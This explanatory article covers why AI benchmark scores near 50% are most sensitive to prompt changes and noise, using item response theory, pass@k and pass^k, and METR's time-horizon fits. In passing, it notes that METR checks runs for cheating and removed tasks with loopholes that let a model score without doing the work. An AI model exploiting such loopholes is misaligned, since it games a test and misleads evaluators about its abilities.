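# Near-threshold success rates on AI benchmarks and their sensitivity to prompt changes

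## What a success rate is, and why scores in the middle move most

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers give to AI models to measure and compare what they can do. A task is one question or problem, such as a multiple-choice chemistry question or a software fault to repair. A grader, usually a program, marks each task solved or not solved, and the published result is typically the share of tasks that the model solved. A score near 50% is hard to interpret because it can move by several points when someone rewords the instructions or reruns the test, and it may or may not mean that the model is close to solving such tasks reliably.

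Terms vary between groups. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from NAAIMES, a network of government bodies in nine countries and the European Union, calls a set of tasks an "evaluation" and a single task a "test item". An attempt is one try by a model at one task. The success rate is the share of attempts that succeed, either for one task or averaged over the whole benchmark.

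Testers usually put each task into a prompt template, a fixed text that gives the instructions, lists any answer options and specifies the form of the reply. One template might ask for only the letter of the right option, while another asks for some reasoning first. Because every task in a benchmark usually goes through the same template, changing the template's wording changes every prompt.

A model that attempts each of 200 tasks once and solves 100 has a success rate of 50%. That figure can describe the model's performance on those 200 tasks or estimate its performance on the larger population of similar tasks. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, calls the first "benchmark accuracy" and the second "generalized accuracy", since the same score can be a good measure of one and a rough estimate of the other.

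### Why the same prompt can get different answers

If the model attempted all 200 tasks again with the same prompts, it might solve 96 or 105. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how much the draw favours the most likely tokens. One unlucky draw early in a calculation can make the rest of the answer wrong.

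Even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most likely token, the answer to the same prompt often varies between runs. Horace He explains why in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, September 2025). Computers round numbers as they add them, so the total depends slightly on the order of addition. A server handles requests from many users in batches, and the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is, affects that order. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which token ranks first when two are nearly tied.

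He sent a model the same request for information about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Starting at the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". After Thinking Machines changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the arithmetic, all 1,000 answers matched.

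Both birthplaces are correct, so that split would not have changed a score, but other splits do. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that in reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, small rounding differences near the start can lead to different chains of thought and change the model's accuracy. NAAIMES therefore advises evaluators to run several attempts per task. For most purposes, each task can be treated as having a probability of success for a given model and prompt, though a single attempt shows only a success or a failure.

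### The logistic curve

Test theory supplies a formula for that probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here p is the probability that an attempt succeeds, θ (theta) is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is a slope that sets how sharply success rises as ability passes difficulty. Ability and difficulty are measured on the same scale. When they are equal, the exponent is zero and p is one half. A model's threshold is the difficulty at which this happens. Plotting p against ability gives an S-shaped curve that is steep in the middle and flat near 0% and 100%.

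The curve comes from item response theory, a branch of psychometrics, which is the study of how to measure human abilities. The history in *Overview and current management of computerized adaptive testing in licensing/certification examinations* (Seo, 2017) begins with the psychologists Binet and Simon, who plotted how the chance of the expected response to a question rose with age. Frederic Lord later formalized the theory with a curve built from the normal distribution. Allan Birnbaum replaced it with the logistic curve above, which is easier to compute and never differs from Lord's by more than about one percentage point. A simpler version, the Rasch model, gives every question the same slope.

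Rearranging the formula gives

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a(θ − b)

The left-hand side is the log-odds of success. At a 50% success rate, the odds are 1 to 1 and the log-odds are 0. At 90%, the odds are 9 to 1 and the log-odds are about 2.2. The log-odds scale is useful because a given gain in ability always adds the same amount to the log-odds, while the number of percentage points it adds depends on where the model started.

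### Sensitivity and noise both peak at 50%

How far does the success rate move when ability rises a little? Write u for exp(−a(θ − b)), so that p = 1/(1 + u) and 1 − p = u/(1 + u). The derivative of p with respect to θ is a·u/(1 + u)², which is a times 1/(1 + u) times u/(1 + u). So

dp/dθ = a·p(1 − p)

The product p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 50%, 0.09 when p is 90% and less than 0.05 when p is 5%. A small gain in ability therefore moves a 50% success rate almost three times as far as a 90% one.

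The same product, p(1 − p), measures the noise in a single attempt. If a success scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the average score is p. The average squared score is also p, because 1² = 1 and 0² = 0. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average, so it equals p − p² = p(1 − p). The result of an attempt is therefore much harder to predict on a task the model solves half the time than on one it nearly always solves.

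The table below applies a shift of 0.5 in log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 1.65, to tasks with different starting success rates.

| Success rate before | Success rate after | Gain in points | Variance of one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 3 | 0.05 |
| 20% | 29% | 9 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 62% | 12 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 87% | 7 | 0.16 |
| 90% | 94% | 4 | 0.09 |

If every task in the running example had a success rate of 50%, this shift would raise the expected number solved from 100 to about 124. On an easier benchmark, with every task at 90%, the same shift would raise it from 180 to about 187. A reader who saw only the scores might think the first improvement was much larger. The same effect appears in robotics. *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (2026), a meta-analysis of robot manipulation benchmarks, measures capability on a scale where doubling it doubles the odds of success.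 Doubling capability raises an expected score from 10% to 18%, from 50% to 67%, or from 90% to 95%.

Noise also peaks in the middle, but a middling score is still a better measurement of ability than an extreme one because sensitivity rises more than noise does. Going from a 90% task to a 50% task makes the success rate 2.8 times as sensitive to ability, while the standard deviation of an attempt (the square root of its variance) rises from 0.3 to 0.5, a factor of only 1.7. Psychometricians combine the two into a quantity called information, equal to a²·p(1 − p) for one attempt. With equal slopes, it takes about five attempts at a task with a 95% success rate to learn as much about ability as from one attempt at a task with a 50% rate.

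Examination boards already use this. In computerized adaptive tests, a program estimates the candidate's ability after each answer, then picks the question that is most informative at that level. According to Seo, such tests are on average half as long as equally precise paper tests.

### What guessing does to a score of 50%

On a multiple-choice test a model can be right by luck. Suppose each task has four options, and that the model either knows the answer or picks an option at random. If it knows a share k of the answers, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4. Setting this equal to 50% gives k = 1/3. Of the 100 tasks it solved in the running example, it knew the answer to about 67 and guessed the other 33. In general, for a score s and a chance level c,

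k = (s − c) / (1 − c)

The correction is rough. A model that can rule out one wrong option guesses right a third of the time, and the same 50% score then means it knows only a quarter of the answers.

Psychometricians build guessing into the curve by raising its floor from zero to c:

p = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

With four options, the curve runs from 25% to 100%, and its steepest point, the midpoint, moves up to 62.5%. The floor also shrinks every gain by a quarter. An increase of 0.5 in the log-odds of knowing the answer raises a score from 50% to 59%, compared with 62% without guessing. Guessing does not affect the noise, because the grader marks lucky and known answers the same way, and the variance of an attempt is still largest at a success rate of 50%.

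### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known current use of the curve in AI is probably the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI. It helps compare old models with new ones, which few single benchmarks can do because models outgrow them within years or even months. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks by fitting one capability number to each model, and a difficulty and a slope to each benchmark. They chose an S-shaped curve because they expected scores to rise roughly in line with capability except where a benchmark is far too easy or far too hard.

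The index applies the logistic formula to a whole benchmark, whereas item response theory applies it to one question. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50%. For Ho and colleagues, the slope instead reflects how widely the benchmark's tasks differ in difficulty. If the tasks are all about equally hard, an improving model starts to solve most of them at around the same time, so the curve is steep. A wide spread of difficulty makes the curve shallow.

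Two models that score 50% on different benchmarks can need very different amounts of improvement to succeed reliably. In an example from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, have the same estimated difficulty of 145.4 on the index, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model that improves from 145 to 150 goes from 49% to 59% on WeirdML and from 48% to 72% on ARC-AGI. The scale is arbitrary, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet of 2024 set at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 of 2025 at 150. By the formula, going from 50% to 80% takes about 7 points on ARC-AGI, a third of the gap between those two models, and about 17 points on WeirdML, most of the gap.

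The index assumes that one number can represent everything a model is good at. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is false, but the index still works tolerably well. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the agreement between predicted and actual results (R², where 1 is a perfect fit) averaged 0.71. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several did worse on GeoBench, which involves images. A real curve may also level off below 100%, because some benchmarks contain tasks with wrong answer keys.

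### A benchmark as a sensor

Epoch AI points out that a wide range of capabilities all produce much the same score near 0% or 100%. A post on the forum LessWrong, *a benchmark is a sensor*, generalizes this by comparing a benchmark to a measuring instrument with a limited range. Every score carries an implied error bar on the capability scale, which is narrow in the middle of the range and wide at the ends. The designer of a 1,000-question benchmark can use questions of similar difficulty to measure a narrow band of capability finely, or questions of widely varied difficulty to measure a broad band more coarsely.

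The post illustrates the idea with made-up scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. A score of 50% would place a model at 161.6 on the ECI, give or take 0.75, while a score of 95% would place it at 176, give or take 4. The margin of 4 is probably too wide, because it is calculated as if scores were equally noisy everywhere, and the post says they vary less near 0% and 100%. Epoch AI models the noise as proportional to the square root of p(1 − p), where p is the score. On that assumption, the margin at 95% shrinks to about 1.7, which is still more than double the margin at 50%.

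### From a middling score to a threshold

A model that solves half of a benchmark may therefore be near its threshold on the tasks in it. If so, a modest improvement in the model, or just a better prompt, would get it most of the way to solving them reliably. Such tasks might be called near-threshold, meaning that the model's success rate on them is well above zero (or above guessing) and well below 100%. The term has no settled technical meaning.

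The expectation that prompt changes move middle scores most assumes that a new prompt acts like a change in ability or difficulty. Such a change shifts the log-odds, which affects the success rate most near 50%. But prompt changes need not work this way. *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?* (Jo and Wilson, 2025) also starts from the Rasch model, but adds the effect of phrasing directly to the probability. In that version, the mathematics doesn't imply that rewording a question matters most at 50%, so where it matters most has to be measured.

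It also assumes that a 50% success rate across the benchmark means about a 50% chance of success on each task. The model in the running example would get the same score if it had a 99% chance on 100 of the tasks and a 1% chance on the rest. A shift of 0.5 in log-odds would then raise its expected score from 50% to 50.5%, or one more task in 200.

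## Check whether the score hides tasks always solved and tasks never solved

The 50% score in the running example fits two opposite cases. The model may have an even chance on every task, so that all of them are near the threshold, or it may always solve 100 tasks and never solve the other 100, so that none are. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues observe in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) that accuracy alone does not show whether an agent fails predictably on particular tasks or fails at random at the same rate.

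A single run of the benchmark gives one success or failure per task, which is too little to tell an even benchmark from a split one. Running each task repeatedly with the same prompt and settings gives a success rate for each task. A histogram of these rates has a single hump around 50% if the benchmark is even, and spikes at 0% and 100% if it is split.

### How many attempts to make

Two attempts per task are enough to distinguish a model with an even chance on every task from one that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest. On 200 tasks, the first model's two attempts will give different results on about 100, while the second model's results will always match.

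Sorting individual tasks takes more work. Suppose a tester calls a task "middling" when its number of successes falls in a central range. The table shows how often this rule misclassifies a task.

| Attempts per task | Successes that count as middling | Error rate for a 50% task | Error rate for a 90% or 10% task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1–2 | 25% | 27% |
| 5 | 2–3 | 38% | 8% |
| 10 | 3–7 | 11% | 7% |
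| 20 | 6–14 | 4% | 1% |

Ten attempts per task, or 2,000 in total in the running example, is a reasonable minimum. Twenty is better if the tester wants to draw conclusions about particular tasks as well as the shape of the plot.

An agent may be able to solve a task that it failed in every run. If its success rate on a task is 26%, it still has a 5% chance of failing ten times in a row. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) records experiments with small coding agents in which the baseline agent failed 83 of 128 tasks in all eight of its runs. Modified versions then made eight more runs at each of the 83 tasks and solved seven of them at least once, succeeding in only 10 of 664 runs. A task with a 10% success rate goes unsolved in eight runs 43% of the time, so a few later successes would be expected even if the modifications had no effect.

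### METR's result for GPT-5

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rates tasks by how long they take a human expert. For each model, it fits a curve to find the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, that length was about 2 hours 17 minutes. This could mean that GPT-5 always solves half of the tasks of that length and never solves the rest, or that it has a 50% chance on each.

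METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR runs each task six times, so "every time" means six out of six. A model with a 90% chance of solving a task would succeed in all six runs 53% of the time, so some of the tasks that GPT-5 always or never solved are probably less certain than they look. But six runs are enough to rule out a 50% chance on every task. If GPT-5 had that chance, only about 3% of the tasks would give six identical results, and METR found that two-thirds did.

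The thirds correspond to METR's original estimate of 138 minutes for GPT-5. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the estimate to 214 minutes using a larger and partly corrected set of tasks, though with a wide margin of error. By the newer estimate, tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours are somewhat easier than tasks at GPT-5's threshold.

### pass@k and pass^k

Two standard measures summarize the plot. Pass@k ("pass at k") is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, averaged over all the tasks. It comes from code generation, where a program can test many candidate answers and keep one that works. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced pass^k ("pass hat k"), the chance that all k attempts succeed. This matters for work such as handling refunds, where a company needs its agent to get the same request right every time.

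For one task with success rate p, and attempts that do not affect each other,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

With k = 1, both equal the ordinary success rate. With k = 5, they separate benchmarks that have the same 50% average:

- If every task has a 50% success rate, pass@5 is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%, and pass^5 is 0.5⁵, or 3%.
- If the model always solves half the tasks and never solves the other half, both are 50%, because extra attempts change nothing.
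- If the tasks fall into thirds as METR found, and the model solves the middle third half the time, pass@5 is 1/3 + 0.97/3, or about 66%, and pass^5 is 1/3 + 0.03/3, or about 34%.

In practice a tester does not know p, only that the model succeeded c times in n attempts. Putting c/n into the formulas gives a biased answer. *τ-bench* instead counts the groups of k attempts that a tester could pick from the n:

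pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. If a model succeeds in 8 of 10 attempts, 28 of the 45 possible pairs of attempts consist of two successes, so pass^2 is 62%, compared with 64% from squaring the 80% success rate.

Calculating pass^k from a benchmark's average success rate is also a mistake. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) explains that when success rates vary across tasks, pass^k is at least as high as the average rate to the power k, and can be far higher. On the split benchmark, pass^5 is 50%, while 0.5⁵ is about 3%.

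Two models can have nearly the same average score but differ in how many tasks they always or never solve. In *Bank-World*, Rupawalla (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol eight attempts at each of 25 simulated banking tasks that involved a conversation with a colleague. Opus succeeded in 44% of its attempts and Sol in 42.5%. But Opus had mixed results on 16 tasks, always solved 2 and never solved 7, while Sol had mixed results on only 9, always solved 5 and never solved 11. Opus therefore solved more tasks at least once (a pass@8 of 72%, against 56% for Sol) but fewer tasks every time (a pass^8 of 8%, against 20%). With only 25 tasks, some of this difference may be luck. If it isn't, a small change in the prompt could raise or lower Opus's score more than Sol's.

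Low scores can differ in the same way. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) tests whether coding agents can keep building on their own code, with 69 long tasks and four attempts at each. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 17.8% of its attempts and solved 24.6% of the tasks at least once. Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 10.1% of its attempts but solved 27.5% of the tasks at least once. On the tasks each model solved at least once, Fable succeeded about 72% of the time and Gemini about 37%, so a larger share of Gemini's were tasks it solves only occasionally.

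### The Beta(p, 1 − p) model

Most published results give only an average. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) offers a guide to the distribution behind it. The paper grouped models of similar accuracy and pooled their answers to get a success rate for each question. A Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, where p is the average success rate, fitted these rates well.

The Beta distribution describes quantities that lie between 0 and 1. It has two parameters, a and b, and its density at a success rate u is proportional to

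u^(a−1) · (1 − u)^(b−1)

In Wang's model, a is p and b is 1 − p. Both are below 1, so both exponents are negative and the density rises towards 0% and 100%. The plot is U-shaped, with more tasks near the two ends than in the middle.

The model also implies how much of the variation comes from differences between tasks and how much from luck within each task. Pick a task at random and let the model attempt it once. The result is a success with probability p, so its total variance is p(1 − p). This total is the sum of two parts, namely the variance of the success rates between tasks and the average variance of an attempt within a task. For any Beta distribution with mean p, the variance between tasks is

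p(1 − p) / (a + b + 1)

In Wang's model a + b = 1, so the variance between tasks is p(1 − p)/2, exactly half of the total. The other half is variance within tasks.

At p = 0.5, the share of tasks with a success rate below u has a simple formula:

F(u) = (2/π) · arcsin(√u)

Setting u = 0.1 gives 20.5%. The distribution is symmetric, so another 20.5% of tasks have success rates above 90%. About 41% of the benchmark therefore lies outside the range from 10% to 90%, which is 82 of the 200 tasks in the running example. By the same formula, exactly a third have success rates between 25% and 75%.

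The variance within tasks also determines how far a score can move. A small gain in ability raises each task's success rate p in proportion to p(1 − p), and the average of p(1 − p) over all tasks is the variance within tasks. The table compares four benchmarks with the same 50% score. Its last column assumes that an improvement adds 0.5 to the log-odds of every task, as in the earlier examples.

| Success rates behind a 50% score | pass@5 | pass^5 | Share of variance within tasks | Gain in score |
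|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task at 50% | 97% | 3% | 100% | 12 points |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 75% | 25% | 50% | 6 points |
| Thirds at 0%, 50% and 100% | 66% | 34% | 33% | 4 points |
| Half at 0%, half at 100% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0 points |

### How well the model fits single agents

METR found that about a third of tasks succeeded every time and about a third failed every time. Both shares are higher than the Beta model predicts. With six attempts per task and an average success rate of 50%, it implies about 23% for each.

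Other measurements mostly show the same pattern. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran GPT-5 with web search 64 times on each question of GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants. Its average scores on the three difficulty levels were 62%, 54% and 44%, and differences between questions accounted for 77%, 75% and 63% of the variance. The equal split did appear on 50 questions sampled from FRAMES, which tests finding and combining information from documents. GPT-5 scored 77% on these questions, and differences between them accounted for 50% of the variance. For the seven other systems they tested on the same sample, that share was between 62% and 74%.

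*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) allows a more direct check. It reports pass@5 and pass^5 for coding agents run ten times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The Beta predictions below use only the average success rate.

| Agent | Average | pass@5, measured | pass@5, Beta model | pass^5, measured | pass^5, Beta model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | 52.9% | 59% | 15.5% | 13% |
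| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 86% | 49.1% | 38% |

The model is far more accurate than assuming every task has the same success rate, which would put Devstral-2's pass^5 at 10%. It still overestimates how many tasks have mixed results, especially for Devstral-2.

Wang's method may partly explain the gap. If one model always solves a question and a similar model never does, pooling their answers gives the question an apparent success rate of 50%. Wang also reports that a + b falls as accuracy rises, so better models have more success rates near 0% or 100%, while the distribution for very weak models usually has a single peak. Wang suggests assigning a success rate of exactly zero to the questions that no model solves. For a strong agent with a score near 50%, the Beta model is therefore a reasonable first guess, but it probably overstates how many tasks are near the threshold.

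A tester who estimates the split from a few attempts per task will overstate it, because luck alone makes equally hard tasks look different. For GPT-4o on GAIA's hardest questions, Mustahsan and colleagues attributed 43% of the variance to differences between questions after two attempts each, but 30% after 64. Wang corrects for this by dividing the variance within tasks by the number of attempts per task, which estimates the variance due to luck, and subtracting the result from the observed variance between tasks.

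### What can distort the plot

Guessing makes tasks a model can't solve look near-threshold. If the model in the running example always answers 67 questions correctly on a four-option test and guesses the rest, its plot has a spike at 100% and another at 25%, and its pass@5 is 84%. Wang notes that multiple-choice tests such as MMLU depart from the Beta model when scores are near chance. A model may also pick the same letter, such as B, whenever it can't work out the answer. It will then get about a quarter of those tasks right every time, and they will look like tasks it can solve. Shuffling the options between attempts exposes this pattern.

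Broken tasks add to the spikes. A wrong answer key can make a task impossible, and a lax grader can make one trivial. If wrong answer keys make 20 of the 200 tasks in the running example impossible, the model has solved 100 of the 180 solvable tasks, or 56%. Such errors are common. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in *τ-bench* because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. For its 2026 update, METR removed 15 of its 170 tasks and revised 53, generally because of confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or loopholes that let a model score without doing the work.

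The model's attempts at tasks it never solves are therefore worth reading, because they can show whether the model or the grader is at fault. In *Bank-World*, all four models failed one task in all 32 attempts. Rupawalla traced a failed attempt and found an error by the agent, which had read how much a customer had already borrowed and then left it out of the calculation.

Mixed results can also come from vague instructions. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran a GPT-5 agent ten times on each task in OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop tasks. The agent solved about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% every time. It sometimes chose a sensible reading of the instructions that the grader did not accept. When the researchers rewrote the instructions to state what the grader would check, the average success rate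 rose from 58% to 68%, and the share of tasks solved in three out of three attempts rose from 45% to 58%. So the agent could already do some of the tasks in the middle of the plot.

Running a model at temperature zero can hide intermediate success rates. If nothing else varies between runs, every attempt at a task has the same result, so every task scores 0% or 100%. A task that the model would solve on 55% of random draws may look like one it always solves, yet a small change to the prompt could make it fail every time. Wang saw a milder version of this effect on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Most of the noise in comparisons between models came from random variation between answers to the same question at a temperature of 0.8, but from differences between questions at 0.2, while the total noise stayed about the same. Devstral-2 ran at 0.2 in the results above, which may be one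 reason its results looked so polarized.

Setting the temperature to zero does not reliably remove the variation in practice either. Bjarnason and colleagues ran DeepSWE-preview ten times at temperature zero with a simple set of tools, and its scores ranged from 18.2% to 21.4%. The average was 20.4%, compared with 31.4% at the recommended temperature of 1.0, so the setting changed the performance they were trying to measure. Testers should generally use the temperature at which people will run the model. With reasoning models they often have no choice, because Rabanser and colleagues note that these models do not let users set the temperature.

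## Locate the threshold by varying the difficulty of the tasks

Repeated attempts show which tasks a model solves only some of the time. Finding how hard a task has to be before that starts to happen requires tasks that range from very easy to very hard, with difficulty measured independently of the model's results. The success rate should fall as difficulty rises, and the model's threshold is the difficulty at which it passes 50%.

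The best-known example of this method is METR's time horizon, the task length at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. Because METR publishes its data, others have been able to check how robust the results are.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Most of METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program scores each one. METR pays professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average to complete the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an estimate, usually an expert's.

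Before the main test, METR tries the model on a small, separate set of tasks. It uses these to choose a scaffold (the software that gives the model tools and runs it as an agent) and to fix failures that have nothing to do with ability. After the main test's six runs per task, reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally, METR fits this curve to the results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

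Here p is the probability of success, t is the task's length, h is the time horizon and β (beta) is the slope. This is the logistic formula from test theory, with log h as the model's ability and log t as the task's difficulty. Written as odds, it becomes

p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

METR chooses the h and β that make the observed results most probable. It weights each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of nine similar tasks counts as much as three unrelated ones.

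The same curve gives horizons for other success rates. At 80% the odds are 4, and solving (h/t)^β = 4 for t gives

80% horizon = h · (1/4)^(1/β)

### Recovering the whole curve from two published figures

Anyone who knows a model's 50% and 80% horizons can work out its slope. The LessWrong user tdko, in *tdko's Shortform*, gives METR's original figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes. Rearranging the formula for the 80% horizon,

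β = ln 4 / ln(137/25) ≈ 0.81

With h and β known, the curve predicts GPT-5's success rate at any length.

| Task length | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 4 hours | 39% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 16 hours | 17% |

The success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. Doubling a task's length cuts the odds of success by 43%, and the length must grow thirtyfold, from 25 minutes to about 12.5 hours, for the success rate to fall from 80% to 20%. These predictions are rough, because METR's 95% intervals ran from 1 to 4.5 hours for the 50% horizon and from 8 to 65 minutes for the 80% horizon.

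For tasks that take between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the curve falls from 58% to 44%. That is close to the average success rate METR measured on those tasks, although GPT-5 had mixed results on only a third of them. The curve estimates the average success rate for tasks of a given length, so it cannot identify which of those tasks are near-threshold.

### Why tasks solved about half the time fix the estimate

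Suppose the 200 tasks in the running example come in five lengths, with 40 tasks of each length, and the model has a horizon of one hour and a slope of 0.8.

| Task length | Success rate | Expected number solved, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 90% | 36 |
| 15 minutes | 75% | 30 |
| 1 hour | 50% | 20 |
| 4 hours | 25% | 10 |
| 16 hours | 10% | 4 |

The model solves 100 tasks in total, a score of 50%. If its ability rose enough to add 0.5 to the log-odds of success, the horizon would rise to about 1 hour 52 minutes and the model would solve about 16 more tasks. Five of these would be one-hour tasks, and only one or two would be four-minute tasks.

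Tasks in the middle also do most to determine the horizon. An attempt's information is again proportional to p(1 − p), so one attempt at a one-hour task is worth nearly three at a four-minute one. The tester has to estimate the slope too, which adds to the error. The variance of the estimated horizon, on a log scale, is roughly

Var(ln h) ≈ (1/β²) · [1/W + (m − ln h)²/S]

W is the sum of p(1 − p) over all attempts, m is the average of ln t with each attempt weighted by its p(1 − p), and S is the sum of squared distances of ln t from m, with the same weights. When the informative tasks lie on both sides of the horizon, m is close to ln h and the second term is close to zero. When they are all shorter than the horizon, the tester has to extend the curve beyond them, and any error in the slope affects the horizon estimate more as the distance grows.

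The next table applies this formula to three models that each attempt the 200 tasks once.

| Time horizon | Expected score | 95% margin on the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | a factor of 1.5 either way |
| 16 hours | 82% | a factor of 2 either way |
| 64 hours | 92% | a factor of 4 either way |

The first model's horizon is between about 40 and 90 minutes. The third model's could be anywhere from about 15 to 260 hours, because the benchmark has no tasks that it fails most of the time. The real margins are wider, because the calculation assumes that the tasks are unrelated and that only length affects their difficulty.

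METR computes its intervals by resampling. It draws a random set of task families from the suite, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks, and refits the curve. It repeats this many times, and the middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the interval.

### Claude Opus 4.6 at the edge of the suite

METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, was just under 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had no tasks longer than 30 hours, so the top of that interval is more than twice as long as any task the model attempted.

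Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the figure of 12 hours literally, and wrote that the tasks could hardly distinguish between models at that level. The suite had 19 software tasks estimated to take a person more than 8 hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and 4 reliably. This is good evidence that the model could do some tasks that take a person more than a working day, but it leaves the threshold vague.

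Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was only about 1 hour 10 minutes, which gives a β of about 0.6. This curve is also shallow, so a small error in the success rate causes a large error in the horizon. If a tester measures 55% at a task length where the true rate is 50%, the estimated horizon is 28% too long at GPT-5's slope and 40% too long at Opus 4.6's.

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time.

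### How much the horizon depends on the analysis

In March 2026, Alexander Barry of METR published a sensitivity analysis that refitted the results in many ways. The estimated horizon for Opus 4.6 changed more than those for other models because it was closest to the edge of the suite's range of task lengths.

| Analysis | Opus 4.6's 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's corrected estimate | 11 h 59 min |
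| Before METR corrected the slope penalty | 14 h 30 min |
| One slope for all models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Perfect scores on tasks under 15 minutes | about 9 h |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Correction for noisy human times | 7 h 38 min |

Until 3 March 2026, METR's fitting procedure penalized large values of β, the slope of the curve. Statisticians use such penalties, known as regularization, to stop a curve from following random quirks in the data. Barry calls this one a mistake because there was no good reason to pull the slope towards zero. It made every curve a little too flat. Most of a strong model's results come from tasks shorter than its horizon, and a flatter curve through those results reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

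Barry tried about ten alternatives to METR's curve. For recent models, the reasonable ones lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. To compare them, Barry left out one family of tasks at a time, refitted each curve and checked how well it predicted the omitted results. The most accurate was a logistic curve with a single slope for all models, which suggests that there is too little data to estimate a separate slope for each.

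**Failures on easy tasks.** In another test, Barry edited Opus 4.6's results so that every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes counted as a success. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the edit could only improve its results.

This happens because the fitting procedure penalizes a failure more heavily when the curve predicts success. Each failure adds −ln(1 − p) to the loss, where p is the predicted success rate. A failure on a task with a predicted rate of 99.9% adds 6.9, ten times as much as a failure on a task with a predicted rate of 50%. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very easy tasks, and a flatter curve fits better because it assigns those failures a higher probability. A flatter curve also reaches 50% at a longer task length. Without these few failures, the fitted curve was steeper, so the 50% horizon fell by about three hours and the 80% horizon almost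 doubled to over two hours.

About 15% of the tasks are public, so a model might have seen them in training. Leaving them out changed most models' 50% horizons by no more than 5–10%, but it cut Opus 4.6's by 40%. Its high scores on five of the roughly 230 tasks accounted for almost all of that drop, nearly five hours. Those five tasks, from RE-Bench, involve optimizing machine-learning code. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized them. Barry suspects that Opus 4.6 is simply good at optimization.

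Measurements of how long tasks take humans are noisy. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. Some of the tasks METR lists as the longest are probably there because the person who did them was slow or the expert guessed too high. Overestimating a task's length makes a model's success on it look more impressive than it is.

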